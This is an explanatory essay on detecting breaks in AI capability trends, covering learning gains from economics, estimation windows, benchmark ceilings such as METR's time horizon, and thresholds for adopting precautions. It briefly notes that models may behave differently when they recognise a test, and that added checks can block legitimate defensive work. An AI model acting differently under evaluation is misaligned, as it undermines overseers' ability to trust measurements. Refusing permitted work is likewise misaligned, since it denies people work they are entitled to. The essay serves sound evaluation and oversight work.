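A low gain works best in a stable regime and a high one just after a break, so some rules switch between them. Marcet and Nicolini used such a rule in *Recurrent Hyperinflations and Learning* (2003) to explain the repeated hyperinflations of the 1980s, and restated it in *Money and prices in models of bounded rationality in high-inflation economies* (2005). In their model, people use a decreasing gain while their errors are small. When an error exceeds a limit of about two standard deviations, the gain jumps to a fixed higher value (0.3 or 0.4 in the 2005 simulations). It starts to decline again once errors are small.

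Resetting the gain to 0.3 gives the old estimate a weight of 0.7, so all 24 old results together count for about as much as 2.3 new ones. The evaluator closes more than half the gap within three results, including the one that triggered the reset. If no more large errors follow, the noise in the estimate also keeps shrinking, which it wouldn't with a constant gain of 0.3.

The weak point is the trigger, which uses only one error at a time, like a Shewhart chart. In the ECI example, the new pace raises the average quarterly result by 1.25 standard deviations. The chance of an error above the limit is then only about 23% in any quarter, so the evaluator would wait more than a year on average for the reset. Without a break, chance alone would trigger a reset about every 22 quarters. A false reset moves the estimated pace by at least 3.6 points a year in the wrong direction, while the same result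 would have moved it by about half a point under equal weighting.

*Anchored Inflation Expectations* (Carvalho, Eusepi and colleagues, 2019) uses a better trigger, which resembles the CUSUM rule. In its model, firms switch to a constant gain when a running average of their errors becomes too large.

Marcet and Nicolini's 2005 paper offers little evidence either way on how well a switching rule fits people's actual expectations. They applied their model to Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, where money growth had alternated between a calm regime and a much faster one. Expected inflation moved differently under the switching rule than under fully rational expectations, but both versions matched the link between money and prices about equally well. For Argentina, the correlation between predicted and actual inflation was 0.81 under the switching rule and 0.78 under rational expectations.

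In a more demanding test, Carvalho and colleagues fitted their switching model to American inflation and short-term forecasts, then used it to predict long-term inflation expectations from 1955 to 2015, which they had not used to fit it. The model did better than an otherwise identical one with a constant gain.

### What professional forecasters do

Markiewicz and Pick (2013), in *Adaptive Learning and Survey Data*, compared constant and decreasing gains using professionals' forecasts of nine economic and financial series. Neither was clearly better. Constant gains came closer to the forecasts for inflation, unemployment and the yen, and decreasing gains came closer for interest rates, GDP growth and the pound. In models that also used past values or related variables, the fitted gains averaged 0.06, at which an observation loses half its weight after 11 more arrive. For the simple formula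 at the start of this section, the fitted gains ranged from 0.001 for the euro to 0.9 for unemployment, so AI evaluators have no standard professional gain to borrow.

The gain also seems to depend on recent errors. Milani (2025), in *Expectations, Learning Gains, and Forecast Errors*, studied American surveys going back to 1968. For next-quarter inflation, forecasters' gain was just under 0.1 when their previous error was close to zero. It was higher after large errors in either direction, and highest after large overestimates. The pattern was less clear for GDP growth, and for interest rates the gain was roughly constant except after extreme errors. Milani concludes that a constant gain is a reasonable approximation when errors are ordinary, which they usually aren't after a break.

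These studies measure how closely a rule matches forecasters' behavior, but they don't test whether the forecasters were right to use it. *Long-Run Inflation Expectations* (Fisher, Melosi and Rast, 2025) finds that professionals' long-run forecasts overreact to news and have persistent, predictable biases, which it attributes partly to overconfidence in private information. An overseer should therefore choose a gain by weighing the delay in responding to real changes against the risk of reacting to noise, and treat the professionals' gains as a description of common practice.

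### Choosing where the data should start

Evaluators can use fading weights without knowing when the break happened. An evaluator who knows the date could drop all earlier data, as many forecasters do, but Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that keeping some of it can give more accurate forecasts.

Suppose an evaluator has n results from the new regime and adds k from the old one. Let the noise in each result have a variance of 1, and let d be the size of the shift in the average. The mean squared error of the resulting estimate is

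(k × d/(n + k))² + 1/(n + k)

The first term is the squared bias from including old results, and the second is the remaining noise. With four new results and no old ones, the error is 1/4 = 0.25. Adding two old results lowers it to 0.19 if the shift is 0.5, but raises it to 0.28 if the shift is 1. With a shift of 1, adding just one old result still lowers the error very slightly, to 0.24.

Rearranging the formula shows that adding k old results reduces the error whenever

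d² < 1/n + 1/k

In the ECI example, d is 1.25 and d² is 1.56. With one new result and one old one, the right-hand side is 2, which is larger than d², so the old result is worth including. With two new results, the right-hand side falls to 1.5, and including even one old result does more harm than good. So if a break is as large as the one in 2024, an evaluator who knows its date and size should stop using the old pace once there are two new results.

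Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most useful when the shift is small, there are few new results, or the new regime is noisier than the old. In the last case, old results steady the estimate more than an equal number of new ones would. If the noise has increased but nothing else has changed, the evaluator should keep all the old results for estimating the average, but use only the new results to set the width of the forecast range. Including the old ones would make the range too narrow.

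Nobody knows exactly when a break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break, in records of 100 to 200 observations. Estimating the date and size and then calculating the best trade-off generally gave slightly worse forecasts than simply dropping everything before the estimated date. When a large break came after observation 75 of 100, the standard dating method placed it at observation 62 on average.

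Two other methods were less sensitive to such mistakes. One tries many starting dates and picks the one that would have best predicted the last quarter of the data. The other averages the forecasts from all possible starting dates, which worked particularly well for small breaks that were hard to date. The second is probably more practical for AI. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 break used 17 record scores, and the last quarter of those is only about four scores, too few to choose reliably between starting dates.

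When there have been several breaks and each one raised the pace of progress, the oldest data are the most misleading. But if the pace rose and later fell back, data from before the rise may describe the present better than more recent data do. An evaluator should therefore keep old results on file even after excluding them from the current estimate.

The evaluator can also give the old estimate as a whole a reduced weight. If the old value is known precisely and the new estimate has a variance of v, the weight on the old value that minimises the mean squared error is

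w = v/(v + d²)

As new results arrive, v shrinks and so does the weight. An evaluator who is unsure how large the shift is can use the probability-weighted average of d² over the plausible sizes.

### When beliefs affect the outcome

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator's estimate does not affect the results. In an economy, beliefs can partly fulfil themselves, as when expecting higher inflation raises inflation. *Slow Learning* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen, 2026) shows that this feedback can slow learning dramatically.

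Christiano (2023), in *Slow Learning and Rational Expectations*, illustrates the effect with a simple model:

outcome = a + b × expected outcome + noise

The feedback b measures how much of an expectation comes true just because people hold it. Beliefs and outcomes agree, on average, at a/(1 − b). If a = 2 and b = 0.75, they agree at 8. People who expect 0 will then see an outcome of about 2. Their belief is wrong by 8, but their forecast error is only about 2, so they have much less reason to revise it. Without feedback, the forecast error would equal the whole gap, on average.

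The table gives the number of periods people need to close two thirds of the gap. Christiano calculated the first two columns of results, and the last uses the same formula with a lower gain.

| Feedback b | Decreasing gain | Constant gain 0.5 | Constant gain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.8 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 8.2 | 43 |

The 120 is rounded, and the formula gives about 112. These extreme delays come from combining feedback with a decreasing gain. Feedback makes each error less informative, and with a decreasing gain, people who have seen many errors barely respond to new ones. With a constant gain, feedback of 0.75 makes learning only four to five times slower.

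The first column also assumes that people start with little confidence in their old belief, giving it the weight of a single observation. If they gave it the weight of 24 observations, they would need 48 periods if there were no feedback and about 194 if feedback were 0.5.

Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to a standard model of the American economy in which wages and prices adjust slowly. The feedback was 0.84, and closing two thirds of the gap took more than 200 years by their approximate formula and more than 500 in a simulation. With flexible wages, the feedback fell to 0.26 and learning took five or six quarters. Learning was also faster when the central bank reacted more strongly to inflation, because expectations then had less effect on prices.

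These long delays do not carry over to AI capabilities, because evaluators' expectations barely affect benchmark scores, so b is close to zero. Christiano and colleagues distinguish their results from research on how people learn about things their beliefs cannot affect. If an overseer's capability estimates lag for years, feedback is not the cause, and the overseer should check the gain, the prior or the measurements.

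Feedback matters more for evidence that overseers help to produce. An overseer who expects few incidents may assign few investigators, who then find few incidents. With this positive feedback, if b is 0.5, the first reports after a break will show only half of the eventual rise. The overseer can avoid the feedback by examining a fixed number of randomly chosen cases, whatever the current estimate of risk, and tracking those results separately.

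Precautions create the opposite kind of feedback. If an overseer expects more incidents and tightens safeguards in response, fewer occur. In Christiano's model, negative feedback speeds up learning, but the overseer learns the incident rate with the precautions in place. Suppose there would be 12 incidents a year without precautions, and each expected incident leads to precautions that prevent half an incident. The expected and actual numbers then match at 12/1.5 = 8 a year. An overseer who mistook 8 for the rate without precautions and relaxed them would see more than 8 incidents a year.

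### Sorting the evidence after a break

An abrupt change in capabilities seldom affects everything, so the evaluator should ask what each old result depended on and whether that has changed. The evaluator can start by rerunning a random sample of old tests on the new model. The rest of the old evidence deserves more weight where the new results match the old ones and less where they differ.

**Capability trends.** Which evidence to discard depends on the type of break. After a level break, only the old level is out of date. After a slope break, the evaluator should keep the last level of the old regime as the starting point and gradually give less weight to the old pace.

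For the ECI, this should happen quickly. Quarterly scores scatter by about 1.2 points around the trend, so a line fitted to three scores from the new regime estimates its annual pace with a standard error of 3.4 points, which falls to 1.5 with five scores. If the pace has risen from 8 to 15.5 points a year, the formula for w gives the old pace a weight of 17% after three scores and 4% after five. If it has risen only to 10, the weights are 74% and 37%. An evaluator who thinks these two increases are equally likely should use 28% after three scores and 7% after five.

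These weights assume that a break has happened. While that is still in doubt, the evaluator should make one forecast that assumes a break and one that doesn't, and report both with the probability of each case, since an average of the two may match neither outcome. The overseer should also recalculate any date by which they expected a dangerous capability, because it may still be based on the old pace of progress.

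Some old evidence about capabilities remains fully useful. The scatter of past scores shows how noisy the test is, provided the test hasn't changed. Past breaks show how often to expect new ones. Trends in unaffected abilities still hold, as the trend in final scores did in TasteVal.

Safeguard tests check whether measures such as filters and refusal training stop a model from giving dangerous help. A pass can mean that the safeguard worked or that the model lacked the skill to help. After capabilities rise, the evaluator should discard every pass that may have depended on lack of skill.

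Tests that an unchanged safeguard has already passed, such as those of a separate filter on users' requests, deserve some weight, but less than before. A stronger model may respond to disguised requests that an older one couldn't understand, and attackers can use stronger models to design their attacks. Suppose a filter has stopped all 200 attempted attacks. If the attempts are independent and representative, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of attacks would succeed. If each old attempt now counts for a tenth of a new one, the 200 attempts count as 20, and the upper limit rises to 14%. To get back to 1.5%, the evaluator would need another 180 new attempts, all of them unsuccessful.

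Evaluators should discount old failures less than old passes, because an attack that worked on an earlier model shows a weakness that the new one may share. They should assume that the attack still works until a new test shows otherwise. Old attacks also remain useful as test material even when the old pass rates don't.

**Incident rates.** The number of incidents can rise simply because more people use a model, so the evaluator should convert counts into rates per hour or per task. Suppose older models caused 6 incidents in 300 million hours of use, or 2 per 100 million, and a new model has caused 3 in its first 50 million, or 6 per 100 million. Pooling all the data gives 2.6 per 100 million, which mostly reflects the older models. Giving the older data a tenth of its full weight yields (0.6 + 3)/(30 + 50) million hours, or 4.5 per 100 million.

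Discarding the old record entirely would be premature. At the old rate, 50 million hours would produce one incident on average, and three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The new rate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 17.5 incidents per 100 million hours. The old record should count for less as the new model's record grows, and this should happen sooner if the new incidents are of a different kind.

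The evaluator should also check whether the two records are comparable. Reports often arrive late, so the latest months may look safer than they were. If the overseer tightened safeguards or hired more investigators between the two periods, the difference in rates partly reflects those decisions. The evaluator should keep serious incidents from the earlier period on file even when the old rate no longer counts, because they show what kinds of harm are possible, and the new record may be too short to include a serious incident.

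## Telling a change in the models from a failure of the tests

Separating old evidence from new helps only if the new tests can still measure improvement. Once models pass nearly all of a test, it stops being useful because evaluators can't tell how far the models' abilities exceed what it measures. A large jump in ability brings models to this point sooner than steady progress would, so tests tend to stop measuring improvement when overseers most need them.

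### What a ceiling does to the evidence

Suppose a test has 100 independent, equally difficult tasks, and a break triples the odds that a model solves each one. If the old trend predicted a score of 50% (odds of 1 to 1), the break raises the expected score to 75%. If the old trend predicted 98% (odds of 49 to 1), the break raises the expected score only to 99.3%. The evaluator then has to distinguish an average of 2 failures from an average of 0.7.

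When a break has happened, one test adds on average

100 × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

to the log odds of a break, where p is the expected score without a break and q the expected score with one. An evaluator who starts at 10% needs to add 5.14 to reach 95%.

| Expected score without a break | Expected score with a break | Log odds added per test | Tests needed to go from 10% to 95% |
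|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 13.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 3.0 | 2 |
| 98% | 99.3% | 0.6 | 9 |

In the middle of the range, one test is enough. Near the ceiling it takes nine, or more than two years of quarterly testing.

Even nine is too few unless the old trend keeps predicting 98%. If ordinary progress doubles the odds of success with each new model, the number of failures expected without a break falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, and each test adds about half as much evidence as the one before. Any number of tests would then add only about 1.2 in total, so with average luck the evaluator's probability of a break never rises above 27%.

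A test's real ceiling may also be lower than it looks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers used for years to compare language models. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly couldn't score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and someone who took 100% as the maximum could mistake those scores for a plateau in ability.

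### Near the top of METR's task set

METR's time horizon has no maximum value, so it fails in a different way. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours, and a β of about 0.6 fits its 80% horizon of a little over an hour. The curve predicts success on 56% of eight-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. If h were 24 hours, the predictions would be 66% and 47%.

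METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a model with double the horizon solves only about three more tasks. Chance in which tasks were included could easily shift the count by two or three. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours, the figure before the March correction, to eight or 20.

Adding shorter tasks barely improves the measurement. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of the measure, points out that Opus 4.6 solves 94% of tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours long, so its 98% success rate on 82 tasks of under four minutes adds almost no information. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much either, because many give the same result every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on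 another third.

Near the top of the range, the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment that counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

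The task lengths are uncertain too. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, according to METR. The longest estimates are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the top horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts, mentioned earlier, would raise them.

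METR had added long tasks to prevent these problems. The top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the old task set and 2.3 times on the new one. METR published the new version on 29 January 2026. A week later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the top of its interval, 66 hours, was 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

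An interval this wide gives little evidence about whether the trend broke. The 89-day trend predicted 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, and the 196-day trend predicted 6.9. If the error, measured in doublings, is roughly normal and its spread matches the lower half of the interval, an estimate of 12 hours is only about twice as probable under the faster trend as under the slower one. An evaluator who had thought the two trends equally likely should now give the faster one a probability of 67%, and less after allowing for the error in Opus 4.5's estimate.

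### A faster trend from the same models

METR's revision also shows how a new test can produce an apparent acceleration. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the wording or human time of 53 others, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which makes the estimated growth 26% faster. Someone who saw only the two doubling times might have concluded that AI progress had sped up.

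METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. All 14 already had an estimate under the old version, so new models did not contribute to the change. METR lists both the old and new horizons for seven of the 14, shown here in minutes.

| Model | Release | Old version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
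| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

An exponential trend fitted to the old figures doubles every 174 days, and one fitted to the new figures doubles every 138 days. Both fits use the same models and release dates, yet the doubling time falls about as much as in METR's headline figures. Leaving out the other 19 models therefore doesn't explain the fall either.

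METR had changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran three models on the new tasks with both programs. The horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Sonnet 3.7, and 116 and 119 for o3. So the new tasks were the main cause of the changed results, along with some random variation between runs. Older models did worse on the new set and newer ones did better, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

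Each doubling time describes progress on a particular set of tasks, so neither is the true one, though METR considers the new set better overall. The acceleration in 2024 appears with both sets. The doubling time from 2024 onwards is 109 days with the old set and 89 with the new, both well below the long-run 196 days.

Comparing figures from different versions is riskier. Under version 1.1 alone, the horizon grew 1.5-fold in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Comparing GPT-5's old estimate of 138 minutes with Opus 4.5's new one of 320 makes the growth look 2.3-fold. Measured in doublings, slightly more than half of that apparent gain comes from the change of test.

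### Longer tasks and outgrown hacking tests

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues needed tests that could measure higher levels of capability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

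The open-ended tasks avoid the ceiling, but a score of zero can hide improvement, as a perfect score can. If none of one model's designs are useful, the next model's could be much better and still score zero. Giving credit for partly useful ideas would let evaluators see progress before any design succeeds.

Such grading is harder than checking whether a program runs. Lee notes that in real workplaces, goals change during a project and people may disagree about whether someone did the work well. Lee expects the gap between the abilities tests can measure and the abilities people care about to grow as tasks get longer.

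Public tests of hacking ability went out of date especially quickly. Many consist of scripted challenges, or of old software bugs that the model hasn't seen in training. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 now easily beat these tests. David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, told Axios that the firm's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, Slater's team considered those benchmarks "useless". Slater has a commercial interest in other kinds of testing, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index likewise reports that tests meant to last for years were "saturated in months".

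If a test can go from useful to saturated in four weeks, an evaluator who runs it once a quarter may see an ordinary score followed by a nearly perfect one. The evaluator can then tell that something changed, but not when or by how much. Constantin reports that American agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the tasks, but models can still saturate a secret test.

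### The order of checks

When a score jumps or stops rising, the easiest check is to rerun older models on the current test. If their scores have moved too, the test has changed, and the evaluator should compare old and new models only on the same version. Rerunning them can rule out a revised test as the source of an apparent break, but it doesn't show which version is better. It also requires access to the old models. METR couldn't rerun some of its 33 models because developers had withdrawn them, so evaluators should keep several models whose files they can store themselves.

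Rerunning the tests won't show whether a new model saw the tasks in training. METR checks for this by comparing results on public and private tasks, but the comparison can be ambiguous. Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about seven hours when METR excluded the public tasks. METR traced almost all of that drop to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 0% to 50%. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks, which suggests real skill. New private tasks of the same kind would help resolve the ambiguity.

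The next check is to compare unrelated tests, ideally ones with different builders, tasks and scoring. If they all show a jump, a fault in one test can't explain it, but a shared cause still could, such as developers tuning a model for benchmarks in general. If the tests disagree, that doesn't prove any of them is faulty, because they may measure different abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the ECI, yet Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

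Adding harder tasks takes longest, so evaluators need to begin before the scores reach the ceiling. If new tasks take L days to build and the time horizon doubles every D days, the horizon will have grown by a factor of

2^(L/D)

by the time they are ready. With nine months of work and a doubling time of 131 days, this is about 4. At 89 days it is about 8, and at 45 days it is 64. An evaluator who planned tasks four times as long as the current horizon, and then met a break that cut the doubling time from 131 to 89 days, would finish them after models had already passed that length. Something similar happened to MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that METR built with Epoch AI. A METR employee who replied to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* wrote that it seemed to have become partly saturated during development.

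Long tasks are also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's tasks puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task, which would bring the cost to at least $32,000. Few experienced programmers can take four weeks away from their jobs, either. METR's staff are exploring other methods, such as having AI models judge how difficult a task is, but many of the resulting measures wouldn't be in human hours. Evaluators who switch to a new measure should run it alongside the old one on the same models for at least one generation, so that they can tell whether an apparent change in the rate of progress comes from the models or from the new measure.

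Harder tasks can show whether a test's ceiling was hiding further progress, but evaluators can recover the missing measurements only by running the earlier models on those tasks too.

Evaluators should also vary how hard they try to get a model's best performance. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose an agent program, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. It then has the model attempt each test task six times and checks that the computing budget was large enough. An evaluator can test for a break by giving an old and a new model the same range of budgets and agent programs. If the gap between the models appears in only one set-up, the set-up probably explains much of it.

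The agent program can affect results a good deal, though sometimes it makes little difference. On METR's old tasks, the switch from Vivaria to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's estimated horizon by 35% and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34%, though only GPT-4o and o3 had a statistically significant difference in scores. METR found no significant difference when it tried Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own coding agents. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* originally argued that METR was underestimating models by not testing them in these agents, but now includes a correction. If extra effort stops raising the score, the evaluator can be more confident that the result is near the model's best, but someone may still find a better method. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes any result weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

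If the ceiling still limits the result after all this, the evaluator should report a lower bound, because an exact figure would mostly reflect the assumed curve. For example, under METR's formula, a model that solves 90% of eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of 72 hours if the slope, β, is 1 and about 310 hours if β is 0.6. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which measures how well the model does without writing out its reasoning, deals with a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the usual curve no longer fitted well. The paper therefore gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

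A lower bound can show that a model has passed a threshold, but it can't show that the model is still below one. Treating a lower bound as an exact measurement can also distort a trend. Suppose the true time horizon doubles with each model, from 4 hours to 8, 16, 32 and 64, but the test can't measure beyond 16. The recorded figures are 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16, and a curve drawn through them shows a plateau. The evaluator should enter the last two as "at least 16", which is consistent with a plateau, the old trend or a jump above it.

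## Deciding when to act before the evidence is settled

Even with good tests, an overseer may be unsure for a year or more whether a break has happened, and has to choose safeguards in the meantime. The evidence determines how probable a break is, but the probability that justifies acting depends on how harmful it would be to act when there was no break, compared with failing to act when there was one.

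### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a break has happened. Suppose a needless precaution costs C, and failing to take a necessary one costs L. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of not acting is pL. Acting is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

If a missed break (L) does nine times as much harm as a needless precaution (C), the overseer should act once the probability of a break exceeds 10%. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. Waiting for 95% makes sense only if a needless precaution does 19 times as much harm as a missed break.

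L is net of the precaution's cost, C, because the precaution costs money even when it turns out to be necessary. If a break would cause harm worth 10C and the precaution would prevent all of it, L is 10C − C = 9C. If the precaution would prevent only half, L is 5C − C = 4C, and the threshold rises from 10% to 20%.

In the earlier example of quarterly ECI scores, an evaluator who starts at 1% reaches 10% about three quarters after a break, on average, and 95% after almost ten. If no break has happened, the chance of ever reaching 10% is at most 9%, and the chance of ever reaching 95% is at most 0.05%. The lower threshold therefore saves about six and a half quarters but causes many more false alarms.

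If C and L are losses per quarter and the chance of a break is 1%, acting six and a half quarters sooner saves 0.01 × 6.5 × 9C, or about 0.6C, on average. False alarms lose up to 0.09C for each quarter they last. Acting at 10% is therefore worthwhile if the average false alarm lasts less than about six and a half quarters. In this example, most would end within a quarter or two, because ordinary growth soon brings the probability back below 10%. If an overseer never lifted needless precautions, the losses would eventually exceed the gains from acting early.

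An evaluator who starts at 20% is already above the threshold, so the precaution should be in place before the first score arrives.

### Uncertain losses and irreversible choices

Nobody knows L exactly, so the overseer should use the probability-weighted average of L's plausible values, which can be far above the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that L is 4C and a 10% chance that it is 54C. The most likely value gives a threshold of 20%, but the average is 9C, which gives a threshold of 10%.

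When the possible loss is extreme, the formula no longer helps evaluators decide when to act. If L is 999 times C, the threshold is 0.1%, and even the evaluator who starts at 1% should act before seeing any results. No realistic capability test will bring the probability of a break below 0.1%, so the precaution becomes permanent, and anyone who objects to it has to dispute the estimate of L.

The threshold also depends on what the overseer can undo. Suppose a needless precaution costs 1 unit a quarter, a missing one costs 9, and next quarter's tests will settle whether a break has happened. If the precaution is a rule that nobody can repeal for N quarters, adopting it now risks N units, while waiting for the tests risks only 9. The overseer should adopt it now if

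9p > (1 − p)N, or p > N/(N + 9)

For a rule that lasts two years, N is 8 and the threshold is 47%.

Now suppose the overseer can lift the precaution at any time, but nobody can undo a release. CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot be contained once they are out. If the harm after a break would last N quarters, releasing now risks 9N units and holding the model back for one quarter risks 1. The developer should hold it back if

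9Np > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + 9N)

With N at 8, the same quarterly costs give a threshold of 47% when the precaution is irreversible and 1.4% when the release is. If the next tests would settle only part of the question, both thresholds move towards 10%.

Climate economists study a similar choice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a high risk of tipping points favour early action. AI is closer to the second case when developers release models faster than evaluators can test them.

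### The case for waiting

An overseer who acts as soon as the probability reaches 10% will be wrong about nine times in ten. The formula allows for this, but after several false alarms the companies that pay for the precautions may stop cooperating, and politicians may take the overseer's powers away. This loss of credibility is part of C. If it doubles C and leaves L unchanged, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%.

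Precautions can also be expensive and delay research. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the controls on its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the added checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A needless precaution can therefore make people less safe by blocking defensive work.

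A delay does not reduce risk by itself either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running existing models from the danger of advancing to stronger ones. A pause in development stops only the second. Any further benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, halving the risk takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety research. The final model needs almost six halvings, or at least 17 months of such work. If the research were half as productive, this would take 34 months, but the scenario allows only 30 months for all development before a rival might catch up.

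Rules are also easier to add than to remove, because an official who repeals a safeguard may be blamed for the next accident, while few people lose their jobs for keeping a useless one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. And holding a technology back can slow learning about it, because some of its effects appear only in use.

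Finally, people sometimes see breaks that aren't there. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give the example of Xerox, which in the late 1980s saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray-based manufacturing method and shifted significant resources to it. The industry never made the change. Massey and Wu also describe the opposite mistake, made by the bicycle maker Schwinn, which dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, lost its dominance of the American market and later went bankrupt.

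### How people misjudge breaks

Massey and Wu ran three experiments with students in Chicago to find out when people make each mistake. In the first, a computer drew ten balls, starting from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. The 40 subjects knew this chance (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and the mix of colours (60/40, 75/25 or 90/10). After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for accurate estimates.

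Subjects reacted mainly to the balls and gave too little weight to the setting, a tendency that Massey and Wu call system neglect. In the least stable setting with the clearest signals, a blue ball should have raised the estimate by a median of 23.1 percentage points, but subjects raised it by 11.6. In the most stable and noisiest setting, the figures were 5.6 and 2.2. Subjects underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, so this experiment shows varying degrees of underreaction more than a switch to overreaction.

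In the second experiment, 32 students received sequences for which the correct final answer was always about 40%, 50% or 60%. Their estimates tended to be too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, clear ones. Random error can't explain this, because the correct answers were the same across settings.

In the third, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. Both mistakes cost the same, so they should have predicted blue once the probability of a switch passed 50%. When they first predicted blue, that probability averaged 90% in the least stable, clearest setting but only 11% in the most stable, noisiest one. Across all settings, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

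The 90% overstates how slow they were. In that setting, a single blue ball on the first draw raises the correct probability from 20% to 69%, and the chance of another switch before the next draw raises it to 75%, so even a perfect predictor would have jumped well past 50%. The 11% may partly reflect guesswork. In the setting that produced it, four in ten balls from the red urn were blue, and some students may have been trying to predict those.

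Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) had 240 students play 20 rounds in a single setting, with feedback after each round. The pattern appeared in 43 of 48 comparisons between settings, and in the last four rounds it still appeared in 40 of 48. The researchers point out that two blue balls in a row can mean a 17% probability of a switch in one setting and 92% in another. But the pattern may be weaker in decisions than in estimates. In the insurance-market experiments of *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, it appeared in people's pricing only when they initially thought a shift was unlikely.

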